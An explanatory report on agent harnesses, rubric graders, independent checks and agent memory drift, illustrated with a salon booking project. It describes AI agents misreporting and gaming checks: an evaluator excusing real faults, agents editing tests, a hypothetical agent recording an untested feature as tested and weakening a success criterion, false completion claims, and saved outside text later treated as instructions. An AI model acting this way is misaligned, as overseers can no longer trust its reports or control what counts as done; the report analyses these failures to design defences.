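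Rajasekaran's earlier experiments with web design suggest that written criteria help even before any work is graded against them. Both the generator and the evaluator had the criteria in their prompts, and the first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without them. Feedback then raised the scores over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle draft to the last one, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that the user will like the result more.

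### An evaluator that excused faults

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

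The evaluator was therefore independent of the generator, but it still depended on the person who corrected it. InfoQ notes that people remain important for the initial calibration. A developer who copies the three roles without calibrating the evaluator may get one that approves almost everything.

### Outcomes in Claude Managed Agents

In May 2026, Anthropic added a similar check, called "outcomes", to its hosted service for running agents (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The developer writes a rubric listing the criteria for the finished work. Each time the agent produces a version, a grader examines it in a separate context window, without seeing the agent's reasoning, and reports back to the agent on what falls short.

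The loop stops when the grader returns "satisfied" or the agent runs out of attempts. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the limit is three attempts by default and 20 at most. Work that reaches the limit gets a different status, so a program reading the result can tell whether the work was accepted. The service returns "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because it contradicts the task description.

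In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) illustrate the loop with a short research brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, including the finances of a named operator. The rubric was more specific, requiring a net profit or loss from the operator's latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the official filing.

The first draft cited a news article for this figure. The second cited a document on the US financial regulator's website, but the grader rejected it because it was a press release the company had filed there. The third cited the financial filing and passed, about 13 minutes after the start. Every link worked and every quotation matched its source in all three drafts, so the news article would have passed a rubric that checked only links and quotations.

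Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover electricity charges, the grader can approve it after finding any paragraph on the subject, but if the rubric requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt, the grader has to find that figure. Putting the rubric in the writer's prompt helps the writer meet the criteria, but it still leaves the writer grading its own work, and the writer won't go back to check a quotation it has written from memory.

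Their grader still seems to have missed that a figure was out of date. The rubric required the operator's most recent report, but the grader accepted a loss for 2024. The run took place in spring 2026, when the 2025 report should have been available. The grader's final comments confirm the source of the figure but don't address whether it was the latest.

Anthropic reports gains of up to 10 points in task success over ordinary prompting in a loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. In its internal benchmarks, success improved by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The 10-point figure is the best result rather than the average, and the announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or separate the effect of the grader from that of the extra attempts. A fairer baseline would give the agent the same number of attempts and tell it to check its work each time.

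Outcomes also can't replace the earlier proposed experiment with a perfect checker and no list, because the grader's feedback names the unmet criteria.

### A manager, an executor and an auditor

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a separate checker with a structured record. A manager keeps a list of the task's requirements, the files produced and the facts discovered. Each entry has a status of completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager can't see or operate the computer and works only from the record and the audit reports.

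In each round, the manager writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits on what may change. An executor has up to 30 minutes to carry it out in a fresh context window. An auditor then inspects the result with read-only access. The auditor can use the executor's report to find the right files, but must base its verdict on its own inspection. The manager marks an entry as completed only if a clean audit supports it, and ends the task when the audited record satisfies the original request. The harness also stops after 25 rounds or when it needs the user.

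A separate checker guards against false claims in progress files. If the salon owner's agent wrote that it had tested the booking page on a phone, the claim would remain unverified until the checker found evidence for it.

Ma and colleagues tested the design mainly with Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, where they work.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, baseline | Tasks completed, LongHorizon-Harness |
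|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks using both screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (34 of the tasks) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The WeaveBench comparison is fairly clean, because both systems used the same model, the same underlying harness (Claude Code) and the same access to the computer. The OSWorld comparison with Qwen is weaker. Its baseline is a published result from an agent that took one action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could choose between the screen and the command line. The gain for Opus amounts to five tasks, from 7 to 12. (The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit the same counts out of 35.)

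On WeaveBench, the harness added a record, fresh context windows and an auditor together, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens. Extra computing can't fully explain its higher scores, since on Terminal-Bench it scored higher with 24% fewer tokens. The auditor used 19–38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the manager used 2–8%.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell how much the auditor contributed. The task was to correct the heading styles in a document through the menus of LibreOffice, an office program. The baseline agent edited the underlying file directly. The headings looked right, but the agent scored zero for ignoring the required method. With LongHorizon-Harness, the executor used the menus, the auditor confirmed that all 15 headings had the right style, and the score was 0.89. The executor had followed the instructions before the audit, so the contract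 may have mattered more than the auditor. An auditor that checked only the heading styles might also have approved the baseline's file.

In another example, the agent had to take screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before repairing them. The baseline agent repaired the spreadsheet too soon and could no longer get all the screenshots. LongHorizon-Harness had listed the missing screenshots as a pending requirement, so the next executor took them before making the repairs. A final check could have found the baseline agent's mistake but couldn't have undone it.

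### A check that the worker can't write to

An auditor that reads the executor's report could be swayed by it. In *Bounded Loops* (September 2026), Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj exclude the worker's account altogether. They note that the AI company DeepSeek had released a harness a month earlier whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

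A bounded loop consists of a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is the agent, the gate is the check that decides whether the work passes, and the budget limits the number of attempts. In the catalogue by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the gate is always an ordinary program rather than a model. They call a gate independent if it is separate from the worker, never reads the worker's account of what it did, and consists of files that the worker can't change. A test in the project's own folder usually fails the last condition, because an agent that can edit the project's code can edit the test as well.

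The gate can pass the work, reject it or report that it couldn't judge. It may give the third answer only if someone started it incorrectly or its own reference files are missing. If the worker's file is empty or unreadable, the gate must still pass or reject it, so that a rejected worker can try again.

The main theorem is that if the harness reports a project of several linked loops as done, the harness's log contains a pass from the gate for every step. This follows from the procedure. Only one line can declare a loop done, it does so only if the gate has passed the work, and the harness logs the verdict before reaching that line. No condition in the procedure depends on the worker's claim to have finished.

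A second theorem limits the total number of attempts. Let *m*ᵢ be the number of attempts allowed at step *i*, and *R* the number of times the project may send finished work back to an earlier step. The total *A* then satisfies

*A* ≤ (*R* + 1)(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ).

Four steps with five attempts each and *R* = 2 can take at most 60 attempts. The theorem assumes that every run of the worker and the gate eventually finishes and that nobody has to wait for a person's approval. *R* also has to be a single allowance for the whole project, because sending work back restores the attempts at each step, and two steps with separate allowances could keep restarting each other.

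The first theorem assumes that the worker can't reach the gate's files and that the software follows the procedure as written. It doesn't assume that the gate is right, and so it can't establish that the work is. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave that to a measured error rate,

α = P(the gate passes the work | the work is defective).

To estimate α, they deliberately damaged finished work and ran the gates on it. They found 47 defects in the gates of a catalogue of 69 loops that had already passed review. In one loop, the worker had to correct a set of accounts. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category, and an empty file met both conditions. The worker was instructed not to delete entries, but the gate didn't check for that.

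After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged files. Without changing the gates again, the researchers then tried a new kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. For instance, a contract might keep its headings with nothing beneath them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23.3%. The earlier result had shown only that the gates could catch the kinds of damage the researchers had repaired them to catch.

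The chance of accepting wrong work depends on the worker as well as the checker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability of a false acceptance as Pr(*W*) × Pr(*V* | *W*), where *W* means that the work is wrong and *V* that the checker accepts it. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, and the worker keeps trying until an attempt is accepted. If the worker gets half of its attempts right, about 5% of accepted results are wrong. If it gets only one in 20 right, 49% are wrong, because each failed attempt is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. With the same checker, accepted results are therefore least reliable on the jobs where the worker fails most often.

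### How an agreed criterion can still be wrong

The designs differ in who sets the criteria and what the checker gets to see.

| Design | Who writes the criteria | What the checker examines | What counts as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three agents | The planner, then the generator and evaluator together | The running application | Every grade reaches its threshold |
| Outcomes | The developer | The finished work, without the writer's reasoning | The grader returns "satisfied" |
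| LongHorizon-Harness | The manager, from the user's request | The computer, with the executor's report as a guide | The audited record satisfies the request |
| Bounded Loops | The author of the loop | The files, without the worker's account | The gate passes every step |

Suppose the salon has three stylists, but the owner doesn't say so in her request. The planner might specify only one booking per time slot, as if there were a single stylist. The generator and evaluator would agree on a test for that rule and the page would pass, but the salon would lose up to two thirds of its bookings. The sprint contract offers little protection, because the two agents check it against the specification, which already contains the mistake.

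A planner can also add features the user doesn't want. The request for the game maker named four parts, but the planner's 16 features included sound effects, links for sharing games and AI tools for designing levels. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for uses of AI, so these additions were welcome. If a user had wanted a simple program, the evaluator would have failed the work for lacking these extras.

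An omission is harder to notice than a wrong criterion. If neither the owner nor the planner thinks of cancellations, the contract won't include a test for them, and the evaluator won't fail a page that lacks them. An evaluator that explores the page freely might notice that a customer can't cancel, but one told to grade only against the contract would ignore this. Nowicki and Bhat recommend telling the evaluator what to ignore, because otherwise it wastes rounds on minor points. That advice saves money but makes it more important for the contract to be complete.

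The checker may also make the same mistake as the worker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a worker and a judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. If an old web page gives the wrong opening hours, the salon's agent can build the calendar from that page and the evaluator can check the calendar against the same page. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes. By default, the outcomes grader uses the writer's model, and LongHorizon-Harness uses one model for all three roles. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they define independence by who can write to which files, and that the worker and gate may still make the same errors if a model wrote both.

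*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured this kind of overlap between graders. The researchers took 84 confident errors by a cheaper kind of grading model and gave the same cases to three language models. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 would have been expected. Some of the 84 may not be real errors, since the human raters disagreed on 67 of them and were unanimous on the other 17.

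### Tests, model graders and human acceptance

A test program gives the same verdict every time, takes few resources to run, and isn't affected by an agent's arguments, but it can check only what someone has expressed as a calculation. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that many apparent matters of judgement could be expressed this way. For example, their gate for readable prose requires an average of no more than 25 words per sentence. They admit this is only a stand-in for readability, and an agent could meet it with short, meaningless sentences.

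Developers accept a model grader's less reliable verdicts because it can judge whether a quotation supports a claim or whether a page is pleasant to use. It does better when it can inspect more than the final result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a trial on 55 programming tasks in which a grader that inspected intermediate files was as reliable as the human baseline and more reliable than a plain model judge.

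Model graders don't always apply the rubric as written. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research and coding tasks. One grader approved a table row that lacked required fields because it contained the main conclusion. GPT-5.4 noticed that an agent had merged some repetitive tests, as the rubric required, but missed others that the agent had left separate. Another grader rewarded an answer for being in the same language as the user's prompt, which wasn't what the rubric asked for.

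*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) defines over-acceptance as a grader passing a criterion that a person considers unmet, and over-rejection as a grader failing one that a person considers met. Of two graders with similar overall accuracy, one can mostly over-accept and the other mostly over-reject, so a developer needs to know both rates. When the grader also decides when to stop, over-acceptance ends the job with the fault still in place. Over-rejection leads to another round, in which the agent may damage something that worked while trying to fix it.

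A developer can use a test and a model grader together. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if work has to pass both, the rate of false acceptance can't be higher than with the test alone, however bad the grader is, because any faulty work that is accepted must also have passed the test. The rate of false rejection, however, can't fall and may rise. If a test accepts 20% of faulty work and the grader catches half of what the test misses, the combined rate of false acceptance is 10%. If the grader misses exactly the same faulty work as the test, the rate stays at 20%. If work had to pass only one of the two checks, the rate of false acceptance couldn't be lower than with the test alone and might be higher, and the researchers' software doesn't allow checks to be combined that way.

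People are slower than software and sometimes disagree with each other, and a test will find a double booking more reliably than the salon owner will by trying the page. But she knows what the page is for, and the software can only get that information from her. Her time is probably better spent reading the criteria before the agent starts, when she could still correct the rule about one customer at a time, than trying out the finished page.

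## Stored records that become outdated or wrong

A feature list or progress file helps only while its entries are true. An entry can be wrong because the user changed her mind, an outside service changed, or an agent wrote something false. An agent starting a new session has no memory that would contradict a wrong entry, so it may follow it more faithfully than a person on the project would.

### State drift and failed retrieval

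*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "state drift" for one such failure, in which the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in the model's context. For example, the salon owner might first ask for 30-minute appointments and later change this to 45. The agent has drifted if a search of the project's notes finds both messages and it still builds 30-minute appointments. A better search would not prevent this, but it would help with a retrieval failure, in which the current version never reaches the context because the search finds only her first message.

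To separate the two, Fan and colleagues took questions about long chat histories from an existing benchmark and put all the evidence in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Two models from different companies classified the failures, and a failure counted as drift only if both agreed. Drift was the largest category, with 16 of the 36 failures (44%). In ten others, the model made up an answer when it should have declined to answer.

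In one case, the user mentioned a small fish tank once, in a question about plants, and discussed two other tanks at length. When later asked how many tanks there were, including the one for a friend's child, the model answered two. Nothing had replaced the fact about the small tank, but it had received much less attention than the others.

The judging models may have overcounted drift. Two people labelled 12 failures, deliberately chosen to include many disputed cases. One person labelled one failure as drift and the other labelled three, while the judging model had labelled six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

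### StateMemBench and StateMem

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to control the cause of each failure. It has 234 invented histories about research, shopping and personal finance, with 322 questions. Each history starts as a list of events, such as a rule, an exception or a changed value, and a program finds the right answer by replaying them all. Other programs take shortcuts, such as trusting the value that appears most often or never recalculating a total. The researchers use histories in which a shortcut gives a wrong answer, and a language model writes them up as conversations. The researchers can then count how often a memory system gives the same wrong answer as the shortcut. Some questions test whether the system wrongly abandons a decision that still holds.

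The memory system StateMem divides a conversation into short units, each containing a fact, rule or decision. It records where each unit came from and which other units it depends on. When a later message replaces a unit, StateMem marks the old one as superseded and no longer shows it to the model. An ordinary program then follows the links and flags the units that depended on it. The model receives the active units, including the flagged ones, and recalculates where necessary.

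With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. The best alternative on that model, a search by similarity of meaning, scored 20.5%, and the model scored 14.9% when it read the whole history. StateMem still gave the outdated answer 49.1% of the time, compared with 64.0% when the model read the whole history.

Marking replaced facts produced most of the improvement, raising the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. Flagging dependent facts didn't help overall, and the score was slightly higher without the flags, at 37.3%. The flags helped with the questions they were designed for, but in the longer histories they also led the model to abandon decisions that still held. Fan and colleagues regard StateMem's lead on this benchmark as an upper limit, because its design mirrors the shortcuts behind the trick questions.

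A stored account of the current state may also be unnecessary while the whole conversation fits in the context window. In another test, the researchers gave the model the transcript and told it to write out, before answering, how each relevant value had changed. With this method, a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answered at least 56.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.3% for StateMem on the same histories.

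### When a changed requirement makes a passing feature wrong

Suppose every appointment at the salon lasts 30 minutes. One entry in the feature list requires the booking page to stop offering a time once a customer has booked it. To test this, the agent books 10:00 and checks that 10:00 has disappeared. It has, so the agent sets the entry's pass field to `true`.

In the fifteenth session, the owner asks the agent to add hair colouring, which takes 90 minutes. The agent adds it to the list of services. A customer then books colouring at 10:00, and the page stops offering 10:00 but still offers 10:30 and 11:00. The booking code hasn't changed and the old test still passes, but the feature is now wrong.

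| What the memory does with the change | What the sixteenth session finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every entry | "All appointments last 30 minutes", "Colouring takes 90 minutes", booking feature passing | The agent has to work out which rule applies |
| Replaces the old rule | Current lengths only, booking feature passing | New features use the right lengths, but the double bookings remain |
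| Replaces the old rule and flags what depended on it | Current lengths, booking feature marked for a recheck | The agent looks at the feature again, if an earlier session recorded the link |

Even in the last case, the old test isn't enough, because it checks only 10:00. The agent has to rewrite it to check that a colouring appointment at 10:00 also removes 10:30 and 11:00.

*EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that links each claim of a successful test to the files the agent consulted. The links can reveal that a file has changed since the test. In the salon example, however, the requirement changed first, so the claim would also need a link to the owner's rule about appointment lengths.

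*EA-Graph* adds an "unprovable" status, which a true-or-false pass field lacks. A claim gets this status if a file has changed and the agent can't get the new version. The system separately records whether to keep the feature, because an agent might otherwise remove working code just to express uncertainty.

### When an old record is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent had to choose the tool that currently worked for each kind of task. Partway through a series of 160 tasks, the right choice reversed without notice. During the reversal, an agent that kept all its old records succeeded in 21.0% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% for one without memory. The paper's method, also called TEPA, withdraws records that new results contradict. An agent using it succeeded in 95.0% of the tasks. The figures are averages over 50 runs, and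 a version with real data files gave similar results.

A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in these tests so that only the memory would differ. The results therefore show how much an outdated record hurts an agent that follows it, but not how often a language model would follow it. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about changed facts and scored 58.3% with all the old records and 89.0% with TEPA. It also scored 89.0% when the newest value simply replaced each old one. That test did not include a comparison without memory.

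Overwriting didn't help in the simulation, where the overwriting agent also scored 21.0%. The agent saved only its successes, so the old record stayed until it happened to succeed with the new tool. A project log could have the same weakness if agents recorded what worked but not what had stopped working.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also give a condition for memory to do more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the memory presents an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the amount by which the memory's correct information raises the success rate. Memory is harmful overall when

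ξη > *b*.

If the outdated value comes up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the agent loses 30 percentage points. The memory is worth keeping only if the rest of it adds more than that.

TEPA can withdraw a record after at least five results if (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) falls below 0.3, where *s* is the number of results that supported the record and *f* is the number that contradicted it. Under this rule alone, a record with ten supporting results would remain in use after 24 contradictions, so TEPA also withdraws a record if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. Counting results makes sense for what the agent learns by trial and error, but when the salon owner changes an appointment length, one message from her should be enough to withdraw the old record.

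The method also needs a label for each fact, such as "appointment length", to recognise that two records conflict. When 20% of the labels were wrong, TEPA's success rate during the reversal fell to 77.7%. Some requirements have no obvious label. For example, a request for a calm design conflicts with a later request for flashing offers, but a program may not give them the same label.

*Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents running on six language models. The agents kept their experience in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Valid experience made the final task possible, but out-of-date experience lost much of that benefit in all four forms. The agents' first attempt contained the right content, such as the right participants, in 95–100% of runs, so they hadn't forgotten the user's information. The more often agents had used a tool, the more they relied on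 their experience of it.

### How a false entry spreads

A record can also be false from the start. Suppose the agent writes "double-booking check tested" in its twelfth session without running the test. In the thirteenth, it sees two test bookings for the same time. It trusts the entry, decides that the test data must be faulty, and adds a note to ignore duplicate bookings in later sessions. In the fourteenth, it finds two records that seem to support each other, although both come from the same false claim.

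*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error propagating and reproducing. An error propagates when it affects later behaviour, and it reproduces when that behaviour leads the agent to store a new faulty rule. Deleting the original claim would stop the propagation but leave the rule about duplicate bookings. The paper doesn't claim that errors inevitably multiply, since an agent in a later session may test the feature and find the fault.

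How long a false entry goes undetected depends on how often sessions retest finished work. If each session has an independent 10% chance of retesting a given feature, a false entry about it will last ten sessions on average and has a 12% chance of surviving 20.

*Coati* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, reports how often claims of completion were false, though for single tasks rather than entries in a shared record. Without an audit, 9 of 112 claims were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of 299 accepted claims (5.4%) with an audit. The difference could be due to chance. One agent had to hide every listing marked as sold but hid only one of six. The other five were further down the page, so an audit of the final screen accepted the claim. In another trial, two audits ran out of time and the system reported the tasks as done. It now labels such tasks "unverified", which would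 also be a useful status in a feature list.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests of an agent called AgentDriver, which performed well with a fixed memory of correct examples. When the researchers added errors to that memory, the agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 real coding-agent sessions for signs of this problem. The researchers found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept using old information despite evidence that it no longer applied, followed by a failure, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. They also built 150 test cases, including one in which a stored record wrongly indicated that the agent could overwrite the shared version of a program. With corrupted records, an ordinary agent acted correctly in 38.7% of cases, while one that first checked and repaired the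 records did so in 93.3%. The researchers chose the errors, so these figures don't show how often real records are wrong.

Most other measurements concern outdated facts rather than false claims of testing. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems on questions about facts that users had later changed. Zep, which links facts in a network and marks old ones as no longer valid, scored highest at 44.4%. A model reading the history directly scored 20.0%, and Mem0, a popular system that stores separate facts, scored 15.6%. But Zep took about 155 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory. LightMem took under four seconds and scored 15.6%, the same as Mem0.

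*HaluMem* (2025) tests whether a system stores and updates information correctly, as well as whether it answers correctly. *MemReader* (2026) reports that on this benchmark Zep made 47.3% of the required updates correctly, missed 52.3%, and introduced false content in 0.4%, so its main fault was leaving old entries in place.

An agent's good work in one session is weak evidence that its notes will be useful in the next. In *DyadMem* (2026), a test of 20 models, the highest-scoring model answered 74.9% of questions correctly even though it had captured only 18.6% of the information it should have stored.

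None of these studies put a false "tested" entry into a long software project and followed it from session to session. They show separately that agents make false claims and that wrong records can mislead them, but not how often agents' false claims end up misleading later sessions.

### Who may change the criteria

An agent that can edit the stored list can lower the standard for success in every later session, while a session with no stored list may affect only its own work. Suppose the agent can't get the salon's confirmation e-mails to work, so it changes the entry from "a confirmation e-mail arrives" to "a confirmation appears on the page" and marks it as passing. Later sessions will test the new entry and find that it genuinely passes. A separate evaluator will also approve it if it grades against the edited list.

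Anthropic told its coding agents to change only the pass field. Peng and colleagues' system, StateWise, similarly uses read-only inspection to check facts that a computer can observe, and asks the developer about their intentions. In the salon project, the agent could record whether the e-mail arrives, but only the owner could decide that she doesn't need one.

People who get too many requests may approve them without reading them. StateWise limits its questions by testing which records affect the agent's next action. It removes or changes one record, keeps everything else the same, and has the agent plan that action again. If the plan changes, the system checks whether the record is still valid. An outdated note about the salon's logo wouldn't trigger a question while the agent was repairing the calendar.

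A completely locked list would also become outdated, because the owner sometimes changes her mind. A better arrangement might let the agent write a proposed change beside the original criterion, which would stay in force until the owner answered. None of these studies tested this arrangement on a shared feature list.

Mistakes about permission can be especially harmful. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes other research in which wrongly recorded permissions gave agents authority that nobody had granted, even though no attacker was involved. If the owner asks whether the page could take deposits and the agent records that she approved them, a later session may start charging her customers.

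### Text from outside the project

Agents read web pages, e-mails and files that other people wrote. If an agent copies misleading text from one of these into its notes, a later session may treat it as part of the project's own instructions, even long after the session that saved it. As Ding and colleagues point out, filtering the current prompt doesn't remove the danger, because the text is already in the store.

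*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three coding tools and found that all three load the agent's saved notes into new sessions as instructions. When they resume an old session, they load its record without checking whether anyone has altered it.

One precaution is to keep outside text separate from the goal record and label its source. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that does something similar with test reports from other tools. If the tool can't prove that a report is genuine, the system may display it but can't learn from it. Under the same rule, an agent could read a web page that recommends deposits for salon bookings, but it couldn't turn that advice into a requirement.

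### Sources, fresh checks and clean-up

A stored entry is easier to check when it links to its source. If "Phone version tested" links to the test's output, an agent in a later session can see what the test covered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that links each short lesson to a diagnosis of an earlier run and to a fuller account of that run. The agent starts with the lessons and follows the links when it needs more evidence.

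However, a record from a genuine source can still be outdated. The owner's message about 30-minute appointments remains authentic after she adds colouring, but it may no longer give the right length. A log can also be incomplete without showing it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a finding that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that the party left nothing out. The harness, rather than the agent, should therefore log which tests ran.

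An agent can sometimes recheck a fact instead of relying on a stored copy. Chu compared these approaches using two small language models that listed patients' medicines from hospital records. During the experiment, some of the records were withdrawn or replaced. With short records, every system that kept and updated a memory used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the current documents. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens in total than rereading everything after 2–14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents still used the fewest.

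A pass field is similar to a memory in this respect, because it stores the result of a test that the agent could run again. If a program can run all 200 of a project's tests in a few minutes, it can update every pass field at the start of each session. Tests that need a browser and a model's judgement take more time and computation, so the agent might repeat only those whose code or requirements have changed.

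Developers can also clean up the whole memory from time to time. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a process called "dreaming" for its hosted agents. It reviews past sessions and stored memories for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the memory. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 sessions and removes duplicates and outdated entries. It saves the result as a new memory and keeps the original, so developers can go back to it. They can let the process update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

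Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests by Harvey, which makes software for legal work. A sixfold increase means that at most about 17% of tasks succeeded before, but the announcement doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks. Anthropic attributes the benefit to things like workarounds for particular file types, so the result doesn't show that dreaming corrects false entries or outdated success criteria.

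Clean-up can make a memory worse. When Zhou, Li and colleagues replaced users' exact words with summaries in LightMem, the share of exactly correct answers on one benchmark fell from 24.2% to 8.5%. A process that looks for recurring patterns might also reinforce an error that several sessions have copied. A developer reviewing the changes could catch the error only by checking the entry against the program, since the copies would all agree.

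### Correcting and deleting records

Replacing a record and deleting it are different operations. TEPA and StateMem hide outdated facts from the model but keep them, so a developer can find out when a requirement changed and undo a mistaken correction. But if the salon owner wants a customer's details removed, hiding them isn't enough. *Ring-0 by Default* found that deleting a memory file left its contents in the saved record of the session. Chu cites a study of five memory systems in which none reliably stopped using withdrawn information in every case.

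Ding and colleagues found that research pays less attention to these problems than to storing and retrieving information. They don't claim that their survey is a complete census, and a count of research papers can't show what commercial products do. They propose six questions about every stored item:

- What gives it the authority to influence an action?
- Which users, tasks and periods does it apply to?
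- Can anyone revise it?
- Where did it come from?
- Can the agent undo its effects?
- Is it evidence, a preference or something to carry out?

A pass field set to `true` answers almost none of them.

The rarest capability they found was rollback, undoing a record and what followed from it. In the salon project, that would mean removing the false "tested" entry, the note about ignoring duplicate bookings, and any code the agent wrote in later sessions because of either one.

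## How much added structure helps stronger models

Feature lists, progress files and evaluators use tokens and time, and a wrong entry can mislead the agent in later sessions. Developers should remove them if a better model can manage without them. In Anthropic's March 2026 post on harness design, Rajasekaran argues that each part of a harness is based on an assumption that the model can't do something by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. But Rajasekaran concludes that the range of useful harnesses moves rather than shrinks, because developers can attempt harder work with a better model.

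Under either view, the benefit of added structure should shrink on an existing benchmark as models improve, so a shrinking benefit can't settle the disagreement. The views differ on what happens when tasks get harder along with the models, and most trials keep the tasks fixed. Most trials also keep the agent in one session, so they test whether structure helps it use what it has already seen, not whether structure replaces what is lost when a new session starts.

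### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness had to use context resets. Because Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

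Context anxiety and missing records lead to premature completion in different ways. An agent with context anxiety may know exactly what remains and still stop because it has little room left in its context window. A model without this habit could still mistake a half-built project for a finished one. Anthropic's November 2025 post named Opus 4.5 when it described later sessions in which the agent saw some progress and declared the job done. The March post says that the earlier harness used Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't clear which model behaved this way. If the November post is right, Opus 4.5 had largely lost its context anxiety but still mistook partial progress for a finished project.

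Rajasekaran first made drastic cuts to the harness, but couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered, and so switched to removing one part at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could build an application without dividing the work into sprints, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the agent started building straight from the short request and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also remained, but it tested the application at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. It was an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably alone, but it still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability.

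The planner result matters most for short requests. Without a written specification, a stronger model still settled on a smaller project, even though it had no earlier session to forget. The same might happen with the salon owner's one-sentence request. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many features each version had, and some users would prefer the smaller one.

The simplified harness then built the music production program in one run that took about four hours and cost $124. The agent worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. Besides the faults in recording and dragging clips, the evaluator found that the program had no instrument controls, such as synthesizer knobs and drum pads, and no graphical editors for sound effects. After a round of repairs, users still couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

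The specification explicitly included the features that the evaluator found missing in the first round. The agent had these criteria throughout one continuous session and still handed over features that only looked finished. This fits the explanation that agents judge their own work badly. Anthropic doesn't report a matching run with sprints or without the evaluator, so the result doesn't show how much effect either change had.

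### One plain session against elaborate harnesses

Machine-learning competitions provide better evidence that models can outgrow a harness. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours to build programs for past contests on the competition website Kaggle. Their own agent, Malena, worked in a single session with a few tools. They compared it with four published harnesses that add search procedures or teams of agents. All five used the same model, hardware and time limit.

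With the model GLM 5.2, Malena earned a medal in 62.5% of the 30 contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four harnesses. None of the four did significantly better than Malena with any of the stronger models. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one harness had a higher average than Malena, although the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped.

Another of the researchers' experiments did span multiple sessions. They divided the 24 hours into sessions of up to six hours, each of which left behind a program and a written description of it. In one version, every session continued from the latest program. Malena's medal rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than that version's (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.8). In another version, every session started from scratch and the submission with the best validation score counted. This version did about as well as the first.

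A fresh start can help in a competition because the best single attempt is rewarded, which may be why handover notes seem useless in the second comparison. On the salon's booking page, however, a fresh start would throw away a working calendar.

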